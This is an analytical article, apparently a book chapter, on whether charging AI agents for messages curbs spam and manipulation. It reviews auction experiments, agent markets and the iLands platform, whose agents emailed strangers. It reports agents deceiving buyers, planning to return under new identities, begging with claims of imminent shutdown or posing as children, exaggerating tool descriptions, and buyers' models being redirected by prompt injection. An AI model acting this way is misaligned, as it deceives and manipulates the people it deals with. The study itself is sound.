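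DALA's own formula gives a different result, because it first subtracts the average value, which is 6.

| Agent | Predicted value | Plain bid per text token | Payment | DALA's bid per text token | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0093 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.03 | – | 0 | – |

C's value is below the average, so C bids nothing. A and B therefore displace no competing bid and pay nothing to speak. The same is true for any three messages when only two fit, because three values can't all be above their average. Agents pay only in larger teams or under tighter budgets.

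Subtracting the average also keeps an agent silent when its message is worse than the others, even if the message is good. If every candidate message is worthless, the least bad one will normally still enter the auction with a positive bid.

### What the auction saved

Fan and colleagues tested DALA on seven standard benchmarks, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4. They divided the essential information for each problem among the agents so that no agent could solve it alone. The table gives results for general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). AgentPrune-R, which reduces the amount of text by cutting links between agents, is the closest rival among the other team methods.

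| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Text tokens, MMLU | Text tokens, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 82.14% | 85.40% | 71.68% | 0.15 million | 3.5 million |
| PHP | 83.45% | 92.45% | 82.96% | 2.6 million | 26 million |
| LLM-Debate | 83.69% | 90.23% | 83.79% | 1.5 million | 22 million |
| DyLAN | 80.16% | 88.16% | 89.70% | 1.2 million | 14 million |
| AgentPrune-R | 83.94% | 95.83% | 90.30% | 0.96 million | 7.5 million |
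| DALA | 84.32% | 96.18% | 91.21% | 0.18 or 0.38 million | 6.25 million |

DALA has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over AgentPrune-R is small. The lead is one or two of the 164 problems on HumanEval. On GSM8K it is 0.35 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 1.35. The paper also reports two different text-token counts for DALA on MMLU.

On GSM8K, DALA used 17% fewer text tokens than AgentPrune-R and 76% fewer than PHP. It used 79% more than GPT-4 working alone, but its accuracy was nearly 11 percentage points higher.

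These counts may not reflect all the computation involved. The length budget covers only the winning messages, but every agent writes a candidate message before it bids. Staying silent therefore saves other agents from reading the message but doesn't save the work of writing it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly finds that delivering fewer text tokens can require more computation, and recommends judging both together.

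To find out which parts of DALA mattered, Fan and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | Average text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.32% | 96.18% | 3.22 million |
| A simple rule sets the bids, without predicted values | 75.77% | 86.35% | 4.13 million |
| Bids not divided by length | 79.16% | 89.76% | 4.91 million |
| Full text or silence only | 79.83% | 90.95% | 4.49 million |
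| Same budget in every round | 80.71% | 91.30% | 3.65 million |
| No payments in the reward | 77.48% | 88.27% | 6.23 million |

The last row is the best evidence that the price itself matters. Without payments in the reward, the agents used nearly twice as much text and answered less accurately, even with the auction and budget still in place. Removing the prediction of message value reduced accuracy even more. All five reduced versions did worse on MMLU than GPT-4 alone, so a team that must share information can easily lose more by communicating badly than it gains by working together.

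The agents also changed how they wrote when text became scarce. With a budget of 100,000 text tokens for MMLU, they stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the subject. With a million tokens, they stayed silent only 3% to 6% of the time, and the share of full-text messages in science and engineering subjects rose from 2% to 31%.

Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that agents learned when to be silent. But DALA also forces silence when the budget runs low, so the agents may not have chosen all of it. The low silence rates are also hard to reconcile with the bidding formula, under which at least one agent per round is at or below the average and must bid zero. A silence rate of 3% would therefore require more than 30 agents. Either the experiments used a different rule or the researchers counted silence differently.

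A structured format can also get cooperating agents to write less. The action-evidence-result format that Huang and colleagues tested cut text use by an average of 38.7% while matching or improving performance, without an auction or training. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, so their reductions can't be compared directly.

### Would agents bid truthfully?

DALA takes its payment rule from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, where a bidder can do no better than bid what winning is worth to it, whatever the others bid. Fan and colleagues write that this remains true in DALA, but the usual proof assumes that a bidder's gain, bid and payment are all in the same units. In DALA, agents gain from the team's total progress but bid and pay in value per text token.

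Suppose the budget is 200 text tokens. A's message is 200 tokens long and worth 10 to the team, while B's is 20 tokens long and worth 2. If we leave out the subtraction of the average, A bids 0.05 and B bids 0.10. The two messages don't fit together, so only B's wins. The team gets 2 instead of 10 and leaves 180 tokens unused. If A had exaggerated and bid 0.11, it would have won and paid 0.10. With progress and payments counted equally in the reward, A's reward would have risen from 2 to 9.9.

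The auction gives a poor result here because it counts length twice. A long message uses more of the budget, and dividing its value by its length also lowers its bid. An auction that added up total values would have selected A.

In the experiments, though, the version that did not divide bids by length was less accurate and used more text. Dividing by length may have helped by encouraging short messages, which are easier for the other agents to use. It also affects whether an agent sends the full text, a summary or keywords, so removing it changed more than the auction. The rule may still work well for a team, even though the proof of truthful bidding fails.

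Sharing the reward creates another problem. If A and B know the same useful fact, both benefit when either announces it, but only the speaker pays, so each would rather leave the announcement to the other. If both bid, the auction adds their bids together as if the team would learn two facts.

### A spammer at the auction

Fan and colleagues did not test agents that try to exploit these weaknesses. Trained networks calculate every bid, and all the agents share the team's goal. The experiments show that a price can reduce unnecessary messages in such a team, but not whether it would deter agents that gain by wasting the others' attention.

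The bidding formula would help such an agent. Suppose a spammer joins A, B and C, can report its own predicted value, and reports 100. The average rises from 6 to 29.5, which puts the three honest agents below it, so all three bid zero. The spammer wins the round and pays nothing, because nobody else has a positive bid. This breaks another condition of the truthfulness proof, that one bidder's report must not change the others' bids.

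Even with a corrected formula, the spammer would have nothing to lose. Payments in DALA are deductions from a training reward, which an agent that somebody else trained has no reason to care about. The text tokens that a winner uses come out of the team's budget. To deter an outsider, the auction would have to collect money or another resource that the outsider values.

DALA's price would also have to separate spammers from honest agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes signalling in reinforcement learning terms as a communication action whose price depends on the sender's type. DALA's price depends on the message's length and the competition in the round, so a spammer would pay no more than an honest agent for an equally short message.

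### Agents with conflicting interests

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which language-model agents with opposed interests pay a fee for each message, though one may exist. The closest experiments cap messages, charge a fee for complaints or require a deposit on claims.

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than DALA, tested the cap. Six agents discussed a question for four rounds. Two to four of them turned hostile in the third or fourth round and argued for a wrong answer. In each round, a central controller decided who could write to whom. It had learned from earlier questions which choices led the team to correct answers.

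With four hostile agents, the team answered 64.7% of MMLU questions correctly. Limiting each agent to writing to at most one other and reading at most one other raised the score to 70.6%. The score was 41.4% when every agent could read every other and there was no controller. The limit also raised scores by 2 to 3 points on two of three other question sets, and lowered the score by a point on the third.

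However, the capped team with four hostile members did no better than a single honest agent working alone, which also scored 70.6% on MMLU. The hostile agents did not try to send more messages than the others, so the experiment tests resistance to persuasion more than resistance to flooding.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) included an attack closer to flooding. Eighteen agents driven by DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. They were instructed to care only about their own gain and could send messages for free. Either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing, unless both had agreed to have a neutral program carry it out. Hostile agents joined from round 51, and their number grew from 4 to 16.

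In the most damaging attack, the hostile agents spread rumours that honest agents couldn't check and made bait offers to use up their context windows. Honest agents earned 13.3% less than they did against simple cheats. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The attackers sent only 1,099 rumours and 766 bait offers, about 1.3 messages per attacker per round, so a limit of one or two messages per round would hardly have affected them.

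The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of the loss may be due to chance. In another run, a clumsier attack appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%.

Ng and Shen also tested a charge for complaints. In one version of the market, an agent could pay 1 to file a complaint that another agent had cheated. A successful complaint brought the victim 3 in compensation, and an invalid one cost the filer another 2. Filing was therefore profitable on average whenever the agent's chance of winning was above 60%. A public record of trades should have made most victims more confident than that, yet agents rarely complained.

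Honest agents in this market earned 852 in total, against 1,209 in a market with free talk and no formal complaints. Ng and Shen attribute the gap to the fee and the penalty for invalid complaints. These explain why agents seldom complained, but not why they earned less than agents who could not file complaints at all. The gap appeared in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agents arrived. Each condition was run only once, so the cause remains unclear, but the result suggests that a charge can discourage agents from sending the messages that expose cheating.

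### Deposits on claims about quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of a costly signal among agents with opposed interests. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, so a seller could earn $6 by selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one, compared with $4 for honestly selling a high-quality one.

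Buyers could rate sellers in both markets, but in one, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. Honest sellers got their deposit back. A seller who lied made $6 on the sale if unchallenged and lost $2 if caught. If buyers challenge false claims with probability q, a lying seller makes 6 − 8q dollars on average, so honesty is more profitable once q exceeds 1/4.

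The table gives averages over five runs.

| Measure | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fraud fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides earned more. Lei and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers also found that deposits reduced deception.

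But the deposits can't have worked as signalling theory describes. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, with or without a deposit, so a dishonest seller could have skipped the deposit and kept the full $6. Theory predicts that under these conditions every seller would cheat in both markets. GPT-4o's sellers were far more honest than that even without deposits, and became more honest when deposits were available. They may have been responding more to the rules in their prompts than to their profits. A deposit separates honest sellers from dishonest ones only if buyers refuse claims that lack one, and this experiment didn't test that case.

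The sellers looked for weaknesses in the rating system. When the researchers questioned them before they acted, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. In 63% of cases, they showed an intention to return under a new identity.

In further runs, sellers could talk to each other, and the researchers planted messages about financial trouble. With ratings alone, there were 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run, fewer than in the runs with deposits but no talk. It is unclear from this design whether the conversation or the planted messages caused the drop. Adding deposits cut fraudulent sales to zero when the messages were about rising platform fees and to one when they were about debt. When the messages were about a price war, eight fraudulent sales remained, compared with about ten under ratings alone.

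## What have charges done to AI agents on the open internet?

The agents in Lei and colleagues' market paid with money that existed only inside the experiment. On iLands, a US platform that opened to the public on 27 July 2026, agents spend credits that stand for the real cost of running them. By September, these agents were writing to journalists, academics and company founders they had never dealt with, mostly to offer paid work.

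### Twenty-three cents a day

People can create an agent on iLands without knowing how to program. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Nature article, the user chooses a name, appearance, purpose and personality, and a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek does the rest. If its permissions allow, the agent can search the web and email people from its own address.

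iLands described the charge in its launch announcement. Reasoning, communicating and using tools all consume credits (the company calls them tokens), and an agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its history. Users can buy credits for their agents, and agents can earn them by selling services.

Kaixin Tang, the founder, reported on X in late August that the platform had more than 27,000 agents, each spending about 230 credits a day on average. Roughly 1,000 credits correspond to $1 of computing, and a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits. Tang also said that 173 agents were dormant and that the company was covering much of the computing cost.

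The average agent therefore costs about 23 cents a day to run, and all of them together about $6,200. At the average rate, the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. A single $20 job, a common price in the emails, pays for another 87 days.

Tang did not say what one email costs. The table shows what each email would cost if an agent spent all of an average day's credits on pitches, and the result of applying the break-even rule to a $20 job.

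| Pitches per day | Cost per pitch | Pitches that one $20 job covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 cents | 87 |
| 10 | 2.3 cents | 870 |
| 50 | 0.46 cents | 4,348 |

An agent that writes ten careful pitches a day needs only one recipient in 870 to accept in order to break even. That is a low rate for messages addressed to people whose work the agent has looked up. But a recipient whose time is worth $30 an hour loses 25 cents' worth of it by spending 30 seconds on a pitch, which is more than the average agent costs to run for a day.

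The agents may not even be meeting that threshold. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, according to Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos e intentan cobrar* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Tang told Nature that users buy about 80% of the agents' credits. If the other 20% came entirely from $20 jobs, the average agent, at 23 cents of credits a day, would find one job about every 435 days.

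If sales are that rare, the break-even rule is a poor guide to when the emails will stop. A commercial spammer eventually gives up on a campaign that loses money, but a user who buys credits because they enjoy having an agent may keep paying however badly its pitches do. The price then limits the agent only if the user becomes unwilling to pay.

### What the recipients counted

Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, made the first detailed complaint in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails*, published on 11 September 2026. He described an email that corrected a claim on his website's error page and then offered to do his research for him. He had received more than a dozen such offers in three days, each priced at around $25.

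Four days later, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that agents were asking for $20 and saying they would be shut down without it, and that some pretended to be children. On the same day, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) listed offers from agents, including offers to check an article for $20, describe surveillance footage from exposed cameras, and explain what an AI agent is. One pitch was a tip for a story about how few people were buying what agents were selling.

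Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, kept the most careful count. He noticed the first email on 9 September, and some later ones arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all the emails mentioned his research. A few contained only questions for him, but most contained requests for donations or offers of work for pay.

| Recipient | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
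| Ernie Smith | More than 12 | Three days |
| Jeff Sebo, as told to Koebler | About 40 | One week |
| Jeff Sebo, as told to Nature | More than 50 | One week |
| Koebler and a colleague | 3 | A few hours |

The higher figure for Sebo comes from Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which relays the Nature article of 25 September. That figure may cover a different week from the lower one.

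Smith's numbers also vary. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026) points out that his article also mentions half a dozen emails in two days and a batch that arrived within three hours. These figures could all be true, since they cover different periods, but they don't establish a rate. favour_ilands is itself an iLands agent, and its post ends by inviting readers to send it claims to check.

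*When the Senders Are Machines* (Kgomo, 2026) notes that the published examples of mail from agents do not show how many people the agents contacted, how often they followed up or how many recipients were pleased to hear from them. The people who came forward mostly write about technology or study AI, so they were obvious targets for an agent looking for someone interested in agents.

The examples do show that the text of the emails varied. The founder of DB Pro, a database product, received an offer of a research brief for $20 within 48 hours and wrote that he could not fault the targeting. Kgomo got a pitch that criticized how his publishing tool was presented to customers, named its real competitors and offered a short memo on the subject. Kgomo argues that better messages make the attention problem harder, because people can reject an irrelevant pitch at once but have to think about a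 plausible one.

### Controls added afterwards

Tang apologized to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. iLands added an unsubscribe option, and Koebler confirmed that it let recipients stop all mail from the platform. Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, a way for people to stop further contact, and deduplication across agents.

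Deduplication may matter most. If Sebo's 40 emails came from 40 different agents, no more than about one agent in 675 wrote to him that week. A limit of one email per agent per day would have blocked none of those emails, but a limit on how many emails each recipient gets from the whole platform would have blocked some. iLands could enforce that limit without charging agents, because it provides their email addresses.

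By late September, the company was telling Nature that it had anti-spam filters and platform rules, but its co-founder Lijin Chen said it could not guarantee that agents would never behave badly, particularly if users encouraged them to. By then, the site showed more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint. If "active" means the same as in Tang's figures, the population had tripled in about five weeks, and the total number of emails would have held steady only if each agent sent a third as many on average.

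### Did scarcity cause the emails?

Smith concluded in Tedium that the agents were working to keep themselves running. Part of this is well documented. According to the company's announcement, agents use up credits when they act and go dormant when they run out, and in many of the emails the agents gave this as their reason for asking for money. Yun described its search for work as something like a survival mechanism.

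However, the content of an agent's sales pitch is weak evidence of why the agent sent it. A language model that has information about its balance may mention it because the appeal is persuasive, as a human fundraiser might. An agent with plenty of credits could send the same email.

Several facts count against desperation as the main cause. Only 0.6% of agents were dormant when Tang gave his figures, and users were buying most of the credits. Some emails did not ask for money. Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Australia, received a request for data on potentially fraudulent research papers. He declined because the data were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up.

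Agents have also written to strangers when they had nothing to sell. In December 2025, the agents in AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One of them sent a computer scientist an unrequested email thanking him for his contributions to computing, and the programmer Simon Willison investigated. The agents had an email account and a vague goal, and they chose to use email without being told to, according to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*.

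An open-ended goal and an email address may therefore be enough to make an agent send unwanted mail, and scarcity may mainly affect what it asks for. iLands could test this by giving some randomly chosen agents a much larger balance. If scarcity causes the pitches, those agents should send fewer than the others. The company does not appear to have published such a comparison.

A fee for each email gives an agent a reason to send fewer. But on iLands, thinking and using tools also reduce an agent's balance, and selling something to a stranger is one of the few ways it can refill that balance without its user's help. If Smith is right, charging agents led to some of the messages that charges are supposed to prevent.

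A separate fee on first contacts would avoid this. If an agent had to pay 1,000 credits, or $1, for each email to a stranger, its starting balance would cover between three and ten emails. It would need to sell a $20 job to more than one recipient in 20 to earn more than it spent on fees. If the dollar went to the recipient, it would also pay for two minutes of reading at $30 an hour.

### A price on a Welsh server

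Some people who received agents' messages set prices of their own. The social network Mastodon is made up of many separately run servers. One of them, toot.wales, added charges for AI agents to its bot policy. Its team announced that agents owed a $100 account processing fee and $10 per email (jaz, 2026).

An agent calling itself Arkady then wrote to the team. It had opened an account that afternoon, before reading the policy, and said it could not meet the terms. It apologized, said it had never posted anything, and asked the team to delete the account.

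At $10 per message, an agent selling $20 jobs would have to succeed with more than half of its messages to make a profit, so the price was high enough to deter such an agent. But Arkady gave two reasons for leaving. The policy also required agents to name a human owner who would stand behind them, and Arkady could not do that either. We cannot tell from one withdrawal which condition mattered, or whether a lower fee would have worked as well.

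The server did not collect any payment. Arkady registered without paying and then sent an email that should have cost $10, and jaz joked that Arkady still owed $110. A posted fee with no payment step is likely to keep out the better-behaved agents first, because they read policies and follow them, while an agent that scrapes posts or commits fraud would register without paying.

Another agent claimed that it could not get around a charge. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier reproduces an email from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It said it had found a market where agents could compete for tasks without proving their identity, but the only suitable task required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50.

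Nobody has verified this account. If it is accurate, the stake kept the agent out regardless of its ability. If the winner gets the stake back as well as the prize, entering is worthwhile for anyone with a better than 56% chance of winning, but an agent with $4.75 can't enter even if it is sure to win. The stake therefore selects partly for skill and partly for how much money an agent has.

### Moltbook's cap on posts

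Moltbook, a forum where agents post and people watch, opened in late January 2026. It relied on quotas and charged nothing. At launch, its instructions to agents limited each account to one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day.

Opening another account was easy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that data exposed by a security failure linked about 1.5 million agent accounts to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A person with 88 accounts could publish 4,224 posts a day without breaking the limit. The accounts were probably spread unevenly, and a few operators may have held most of them.

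According to the same analysis, operators could easily automate both registration and posting, and the "agents" could be hijacked accounts, scripts written by a person, or people posting by hand. A flood of posts on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of how language-model agents behave when posting is free, and better evidence of what a few people can do when accounts are free.

In an early study of the site, David Holtz of Columbia University found that about a third of messages were exact copies of a few widely repeated texts. The cap could not prevent this because it only counted each account's posts and did not check whether another account had already published the same text. A small fee per post would have made mass copying more expensive, but original posts would have cost the same as copies.

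### When curl stopped paying for bug reports

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used by a vast number of devices, responded to a flood of invalid security reports by ending payments for valid ones. The project had paid people who found security flaws in it since 2019. Language models later made it possible to produce a convincing report in minutes, while the small team of maintainers could need hours to establish that the flaw did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described real vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

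Supporters suggested that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was sound. Stenberg agreed in July 2025 that this would slow the flood of reports, but he considered it a hostile way for an open project to treat people who might be helping it. Neither curl nor HackerOne, the company that handled curl's reports, had a system for collecting the fees.

An invented example shows how well such a deposit might separate careless reporters from careful ones. Suppose a valid report earns $500. A careless reporter with a 2% chance of being right expects to earn $10, so a deposit of $10.21 or more would make them lose money on average. A careful researcher who is right half the time expects $250 and will put up any deposit below $500. The range between these two deposits is wide because maintainers check every claim before deciding who gets the money back. A $20 deposit would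 be enough to deter the careless reporter, though it might still be an obstacle for a student without a bank card.

curl ended its payments at the end of January 2026 instead. In terms of the break-even rule, this lowers the gain g from a successful report and leaves the cost c alone. It needs no payment system and deters people who submitted reports only for the money. It also takes the reward away from the researchers who had earned it, whereas a refundable deposit would have cost them almost nothing. They can still gain public credit for a discovery, and so can careless reporters.

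By April, Stenberg was saying that the worthless reports had almost disappeared. But the curl team was busier than before because it was receiving more reports in total, many of them good and most of them prepared with the help of AI. Language models had improved considerably over the same months, so it's unclear how much of the change came from ending the payments.

### Paying for each page

The fee that Stenberg ruled out would be easier to collect if programs could pay one another automatically. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, has long reserved the code 402 for "Payment Required", but websites rarely used it. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, which uses the code to sell individual requests:

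1. An agent requests a page or a service.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and an address for the payment.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment, often through an outside company that also completes the transfer, and returns what the agent asked for.

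The agent needs no account or subscription, and the price can be a fraction of a cent.

Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, announced a related service called pay per crawl in July 2025 and began testing it with selected customers. A website owner sets one price per request for the whole site and decides whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. A crawler can state in advance the most it will pay, or wait for a 402 response and accept the price. It must sign its requests cryptographically so that nobody else can run up its bill. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner.

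Even a small charge per request would cost a crawler far more than solving a puzzle does. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2 million daily requests that passed Anubis at the Linux kernel archive would have cost $2,000 a day, compared with a fraction of a cent for the electricity to solve the puzzles.

The archive's crawlers would probably not pay the charge, though, because they pose as ordinary browsers on home internet connections. Pay per crawl charges only crawlers that identify themselves. Others get in free unless Cloudflare detects them, and then it can block them. The price may still earn money from companies that want a lawful, reliable supply of pages.

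With x402, a server can require payment from every visitor without having to detect which ones are bots. Ordinary browsers have no built-in way to pay, so a public website that did this would lose most of its human readers. The protocol fits services whose customers are all programs, such as a database that agents query.

Neither company appears to have published a comparison of abusive traffic with and without the charge. Payment counts can't replace that comparison because they leave out senders that gave up or got in without paying. On a public blockchain, one party can also pay itself from a second wallet for little more than the transaction fee, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that many separate agents are buying anything.

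## Do charges stop manipulation, and whom do they shut out?

Charging for each action costs the most for senders that have to act many times. Some manipulation requires this, as when a seller posts hundreds of fake reviews, votes repeatedly for its own product, or crowds a ranking with copies of one offer. Other manipulation takes only a few messages, such as a false claim to one large buyer, or text that a buying agent's language model mistakes for an instruction from its owner.

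### Many messages or a few

Suppose two schemes would each earn $1,000, but one needs a million messages and the other needs ten. The table shows how a fee of one cent per message affects each.

| Messages needed | Total fee | Profit after the fee | Fee per message that ends the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 | More than 0.1 cents |
| 10 | $0.10 | $999.90 | More than $100 |

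A $100 fee would also end almost all honest selling, since the honest chair seller expects to earn only 4 cents per message.

Fake reviews fall between these extremes. If a product has 40 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, its seller needs 80 fake five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.5. At $1 per review, that costs $80. A product with no reviews needs only one. The charge also falls on honest reviewers, who usually gain nothing from posting, so even a small fee may deter more honest reviews than fake ones. A platform could instead accept reviews only from buyers. A seller that buys its own product gets most of its money back, but still pays the platform's commission on every fake review.

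### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which a language model acted for each customer and each competing business. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of them was worth nothing. The buying agents searched a catalogue, questioned sellers, received offers and paid, with no charge for messages.

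The agents usually took the first offer that arrived. The figures in the table come from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the study. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Buying agent's model | Took the first offer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
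| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But when GPT-4.1 chose contractors in their experiment, it took the first offer only about 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on only about 15 purchases. If the three offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a companion test of search order, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. In that case, the experiment shows that sellers gain from speed, but not how often buyers would miss a better offer.

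The buying agents did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, and its customers also ended up worse off.

In another test, the researchers added manipulative text to one seller's description. They tried invented awards, invented popularity, false warnings about competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the language model reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection sent every payment to the manipulative seller. The two small models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, also paid that seller more when it claimed awards or popularity.

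### A fee, a delay or a batch

The experiments did not include a charge or a change in when offers arrive, but the results suggest what each would do.

| Problem | Fee per offer or listing | Same delay for every offer | Offers collected and shown together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first offer wins | Slow sellers drop out first | No change | Speed stops mattering |
| Too many options | Fewer options | No change | Fewer only if the batch has a limit |
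| False claims and prompt injection | Little change | No change | No change |

A fee could make the race for speed worse. Suppose a sale earns $5 and buyers behave like Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fastest seller expects $4.67 from its offer, and the third-fastest expects 33 cents. With a 50-cent fee, the third-fastest seller would drop out, even if it had the better product.

Holding every offer for a minute preserves the order of arrival, but a random wait can change it. If one seller answers in one second and another in three, and the platform adds a random wait of up to a minute to each, the faster seller comes first only 53% of the time. A computational puzzle would instead favor the seller with the best hardware, who would finish it first.

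Collecting offers for a fixed period removes the advantage more completely. In the benchmark *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), four merchants bid simultaneously without seeing one another's offers, and the customer accepts the offer it values most. The drawback of batching is the wait. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) analyses batches for financial traders, where priority within a batch is random and a trader who leaves an order for the next batch bears the cost of waiting. A minute's wait hardly matters for an order of office chairs.

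The platform can also deal with excess choice without charging anyone, by returning three good matches instead of a hundred. Finding good matches requires good search, which depends on what sellers write about themselves.

### One description per seller

A more recent experiment, *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), shows what sellers can do with a single short text when speed gives them no advantage. The researchers took ten real data tools that compete for users on each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram. They first ran every tool on every target to learn which questions each could answer. A selling agent then wrote a description of at most 300 characters for each tool. Buying agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw all ten descriptions in random order and picked a tool for each of 360 questions. The selling agents could rewrite their descriptions before each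 of 19 further rounds. Their instructions were to get chosen more often and did not mention honesty.

The researchers used five models as sellers, and with all five, the descriptions came to exaggerate what the tools delivered. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions. On the Amazon tools, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

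The damage came from ten descriptions, so a limit on volume would not have prevented it. A charge for each rewrite would have had to be large compared with the value of a sale. Four of the ten tools on each platform could answer almost nothing, and buyers never chose them under their original descriptions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, buyers chose these four between 867 and 1,926 times per market, or at least 11 times per rewrite. If each choice earned a cent, a one-cent charge per rewrite would have taken less than a tenth of the gain.

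Tang and colleagues see this as cheap talk from sellers that always want the sale. Their remedy is for the platform, which can observe the tools running, to publish what each tool actually returns beside its description. The Gemini sellers also exaggerated only mildly when a sentence added to their instructions asked them to claim only what their tool returns. But a seller's owner writes those instructions and may prefer to leave the sentence out.

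### What one conversation can be worth

A per-message fee deters persuasion only if it exceeds what a message earns. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports how much money persuasion can raise from human readers. In one of its four experiments, people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

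The typical conversation had five messages from each side, so the model raised about 4.3 pence per message and the fundraisers 1.3 pence. After a fee of 2 pence per message, the model would still make 11 pence per conversation, while the fundraisers would lose 3 pence before wages. The same fee would make Storm's pharmacy spam far too expensive to be profitable.

These figures are for whole conversations, and a single message might raise nothing. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas few strangers would give an unknown sender ten minutes. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but that wouldn't matter to a fraudster that already had the money.

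The other three experiments measured changes of opinion on British political issues. The models beat every group of people they faced, including champion debaters. Their advantage seems to have come from the amount they wrote. They produced 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

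A fee per message gives the sender a reason to put more into each one, which is what made the models persuasive. A price per word, or a limit on length and speed, would target the source of their advantage, though the experiment changed length and speed together and so does not show which mattered more. But a price per word would discourage true statements as much as false ones. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which partners had given them false information.

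A manipulative message does not have to be tailored to its reader, either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive.

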